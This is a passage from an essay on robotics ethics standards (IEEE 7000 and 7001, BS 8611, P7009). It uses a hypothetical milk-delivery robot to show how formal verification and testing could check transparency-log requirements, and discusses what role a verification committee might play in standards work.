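IEEE 7000 and BS 8611 are mainly about how developers work. An auditor can check whether the developers of the milk robot consulted wheelchair users, recorded their concerns and linked each one to a requirement. The evidence consists of documents and interviews, so model checking and simulation contribute little.

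Two companies can both follow IEEE 7000 well and build very different delivery robots. Suppose both learn that customers want fast deliveries and wheelchair users want room to pass. One company ranks speed higher, and its robot keeps moving unless somebody blocks its path. The other ranks access higher, and its robot pulls over within two seconds whenever a wheelchair comes within 5 m on a narrow pavement. Both companies could have complete records and pass an audit.

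Verification becomes useful once the process has produced a requirement. The second company can write its rule as

G (wheelchair within 5 m ∧ narrow pavement → F[0,2] pulled over)

and check it in the usual ways. A model checker can search the robot's decisions for a case where it fails to pull over, and tests can measure how often the camera recognises a wheelchair. Neither can show that the company was right to put access before speed.

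Other standards set requirements for the machine itself, and verification can supply most of the evidence that the machine meets them. To check a fail-safe mechanism, for example, engineers can disconnect the milk robot's camera and see whether the robot stops safely. Most of 7001's levels for users and investigators describe features that the robot either has or lacks, so a verifier can treat those levels like any other requirement on the machine. Winfield and colleagues still call 7001 a process standard, because designers may choose how to provide each kind of transparency. The levels for lawyers, however, depend on matters such as whether the company carried out an ethical risk assessment, which somebody has to check in the company's files.

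### Deriving a test from a transparency level

The levels for accident investigators make a good example. Winfield and colleagues summarise the draft's requirements for robots roughly as follows:

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's actions |
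| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry-standard format, which also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions, in the same log |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

These levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the level through an ethical risk assessment, for which BS 8611 provides a method. Their fictional hospital vacuum cleaner goes no higher than level 3 because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Suppose the milk robot's developers choose level 4 because the robot decides when to cross a road, and a wrong decision could kill somebody.

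They first have to define "high-level decision" and "reason". A high-level decision could be the choice of a new plan, such as crossing, waiting or turning back, but not a small steering correction. If the robot's decisions come from an agent program, the reason can be the goal and beliefs that led the program to select the plan. A log entry might record the time, the plan "start crossing", the goal "reach the shop" and the belief "road clear".

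The specification then needs three parts:

- Completeness: G (decision → F[0,0.1] entry saved), with times in seconds. Every decision has an entry in permanent memory within a tenth of a second.
- Faithfulness: the goal and beliefs in the entry are the ones the program used.
- Durability: saved entries survive a collision or a loss of power.

The deadline matters because a collision may cut the power. If the robot saved its log only every half-second, the missing entry could be the decision that caused the accident. Faithfulness follows from the draft's definition of transparency, which requires the information to be honest.

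| Part | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Model-check the agent program, and time the saving on the real computer | A proof that an entry follows every decision, plus measured delays |
| Faithfulness | Run the program again from the recorded goal and beliefs, then change one belief | The same decision the first time, and a different one after the change |
| Durability | Cut the power and stage collisions just after a decision | The entries recovered from each trial |

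The faithfulness test can expose a false explanation. Suppose the log records "road clear" as the reason for crossing. If engineers change that belief to "car approaching", the program should wait. If it still crosses, the recorded reason made no difference to the decision.

If the robot went through 60 power cuts without losing an entry, that would support a claim that it loses its last entry in fewer than one power cut in 20. The draft's only test is whether each feature is demonstrably present, so the developers or an assessor would have to decide whether that is reliable enough.

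A strict assessor could also place the milk robot at level 2 instead of level 3, however well it records its reasons, if no recognised log format suits a pavement robot. According to Winfield and colleagues, road vehicles had a standard log format in 2021, but robots in general did not. Winfield presented a draft open standard for an "ethical black box" for social robots at the technical committee's seminar in July 2023.

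A perfect log could show that the robot crossed because it believed the road was clear. But if that belief came from a neural network, the log would not explain why the network missed the car, and investigators would have to study the recorded images. A robot steered by one large network might have no separate goals and beliefs to record. A robot could also pass all these tests while making bad decisions, as long as it recorded its reasons for them.

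### How the committee is connected to ethics work

The committee's stated scope already includes ethics. Araiza-Illan and colleagues describe it as covering tools for analysing "safety, reliability, security, and ethical constraints". They also list verification standards and certification processes as topics of interest, and mention the field's relevance to machine ethics.

The committee's events also cover the subject. Its website, maintained by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, lists awards from two workshops at large robotics conferences in 2024. One workshop covered what "responsible robotics" means from academic, government and philosophical perspectives. The other was about building and evaluating ethical robots, and its best paper was on planning under social norms. The website does not list the organisers of either workshop, so the awards show that the committee supported the workshops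 but not how much of the work it did.

The strongest connection is through individual people. Three of the nine authors of the committee's roadmap have also worked on ethics standards or related documents:

| Roadmap author | Ethics work |
|---|---|
| Michael Fisher | BSI's robotics committee, especially BS 8611; the IEEE 7009 working group; *Ethically Aligned Design* |
| Louise Dennis | IEEE 7001; *Ethically Aligned Design* |
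| Joanna Olszewska | IEEE 7001; a paper on IEEE 7007; the vote on IEEE 7000 |

Fisher's page at the University of Manchester also describes him as a co-chair of the committee, although the committee's own website now lists others. He, Farrell, Wallace and other colleagues wrote about the drafting of 7009 in *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021). Dennis and Olszewska are both in the author list of the published *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, along with Winfield, Watson and colleagues. Olszewska also co-wrote a paper on 7007, *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2024), with Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues. These people can carry ideas between the two fields, but their membership is not a formal agreement between the committee and any standards group.

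*Ethically Aligned Design*, a report from the IEEE Standards Association's ethics initiative, contains the clearest request for verification. Its chapter on embedding values recommends documenting and designing systems "so as to permit the use of strong verification and validation techniques". It also recommends that evaluators state how strong their technique was. A strong technique covers every behaviour a system could show in the chosen scenarios, while a weaker one only samples those behaviours.

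This advice is sensible, but it isn't an independent endorsement of the committee's field, because Dennis and Fisher contributed to the chapter, which cites their 2016 work on verifying ethical choices. The other contributors included philosophers and psychologists, and much of the chapter concerns work that verifiers don't usually do. For example, it recommends studying which norms a community follows and checking whether its members expect the same behaviour from a robot as from a person. This check matters because proving that the milk robot queues politely is of limited use if shoppers would prefer it to wait outside.

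### Whether ethics standards change designs

Other standards bodies and public authorities have taken an interest in the IEEE series. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022. *AI Watch* (2023), a report by Soler Garrido and Tolan for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, analysed IEEE standards and certification criteria against the EU's proposed AI Act. It found that several of the documents were highly relevant and that some filled gaps in existing standards. But the report assessed the documents' contents, so its findings don't show how widely developers use them.

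Researchers have used 7001 to design a robot's behaviour in at least one experiment. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, published in 2024, studies how people react to service robots. For one version of the interaction, the researchers followed the standard's specifications for users and bystanders. They had the robot give more and better information, supported by gestures, and put up signs in the room. This shows that 7001 is specific enough to guide a design. However, the researchers wanted a transparent robot for their experiment, whereas a company would also have to consider the cost.

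The evidence on IEEE 7000 comes mostly from people who helped to develop it. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, report that case studies have tested the method. Spiekermann was vice chair of the working group and Winkler was a member. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) mentions four case studies, including one with a start-up that offers medical consultations by video. These studies show that a company can apply the method with help from the people who developed it. A better test would have people judge designs from teams that used 7000 and from similar teams that did not, without knowing which were which.

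One experiment gives some reason to doubt that ethics standards change developers' decisions. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions. Telling participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers. A code is a weaker intervention than a standard like IEEE 7000, because the standard assigns roles and requires records. The result is a more serious concern for guidance such as BS 8611, which developers can ignore unless a customer or regulator asks for evidence.

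Certification could give companies a stronger reason to make changes. PNNL (2020), an American national laboratory whose staff took part, reported that the IEEE had finished the first phase of an ethics certification programme covering transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. If the IEEE published how many systems failed their first assessment and what their makers changed to pass, outsiders could judge the programme's effect on designs.

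Cost is a smaller obstacle for the IEEE standards, because 7000, 7001, 7007 and 7009 are free. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 sold for about €263. A robot manufacturer could easily afford that, but the price may deter students and small charities who want to check a manufacturer's claims.

### Four possible roles for the committee

**Supplying methods** is closest to the committee's existing work. For each testable clause in an ethics standard, committee members could publish a specification, a test and a description of how strong the resulting evidence would be, as in the example of the milk robot's log. They could do this without deciding which values matter most. For instance, the method behind the 2016 aircraft proof would work for any ranking of principles.

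A proof can make a poor requirement seem sound. A manufacturer could advertise a robot as "verified ethical" when the proof covers only a ranking that the manufacturer chose. The committee could reduce this risk by asking researchers to state, with every result, who chose the requirement and whom they consulted.

A verification committee could tell standards writers which clauses in a draft cannot be tested, while the draft is still easy to change. The group that wrote 7001 would probably have welcomed such help. Winfield and colleagues describe how hard it was to write definitions general enough for every autonomous system but precise enough for somebody to decide whether a feature was present. Leahy and colleagues hope that a more unified approach to ethical requirements will reveal properties that existing specification languages cannot express. They add that some properties may be undecidable,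 meaning that no general procedure could settle them in every case.

But standards writers might respond by removing whatever is hard to test, and the measurable features would then displace the values they were supposed to protect. Level 3 for users in the 7001 draft shows how this could happen. It requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?", which is meant to give users the right amount of confidence in the robot. A tester can easily confirm that the function exists, but Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

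Suppose 100 people watch the milk robot misjudge a gap in the traffic. If the robot gives no explanation, 60 of them notice the mistake, but if it gives a fluent one, only 40 do. The explanation gives the robot a higher level of transparency but makes its users worse at spotting its errors.

Committee members could guard against this by sorting clauses instead of just passing or rejecting them. Some clauses are testable as written. Others become testable once somebody sets a threshold, such as how quickly the robot must save its log. The rest need human judgement, for example about whether an explanation is respectful to a confused customer. These should stay in the standard, with a description of who should make the judgement and how. Some risk would remain, because a company short of time may still concentrate on the clauses that produce a score.

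The committee could write ethics standards itself. Its roadmap calls for standards on specifying ethical, legal and social expectations. Its members understand better than most people what makes a requirement testable, so they might avoid vague clauses from the start. The draft guide P2817 shows that people from this community can organise a standards project.

However, a technical committee would still need a sponsor and a working group, and it could add to the fragmentation criticised in its roadmap. Its members also lack the range of expertise to decide how a robot should balance one person's privacy against another's safety. The group behind *Ethically Aligned Design* recruited lawyers and philosophers for this kind of question, and the committee would duplicate that group if it did the same. Members who want to write standards can join a working group as individuals, as Fisher, Dennis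 and Olszewska have done.

Some critics of technical standards would prefer engineers to keep out of value questions altogether. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights through such standards, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to decide them, though they accept that standards can encourage good practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly concludes that neither the AI Act nor its technical standards are likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions the act raises.

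This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a robot respects people's rights, but a weaker reason for verifiers to avoid ethics standards, because engineers make value judgements whenever they turn an expectation into a specification. For example, the possible repairs to the home-care robot's rules gave different weight to a refusal of help. Somebody has to choose between them, and if verifiers stay away, programmers may do so without anyone else noticing.

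The committee should probably supply methods and review draft clauses, while groups with wider membership choose the values. Because of the legal argument, though, verifiers should describe their results only as evidence about particular requirements and leave questions of rights to courts and legislators.

P7009.1 would be a good place to begin. This draft deals with interventions after a system behaves abnormally, which is close to the committee's work on monitors and fallbacks. Wallace notes that the working group is open to anyone interested, so committee members could take part without waiting for a formal agreement. For each proposed intervention, they could ask what test would show that it works, and who should decide whether the system should stop, slow down or call for help.
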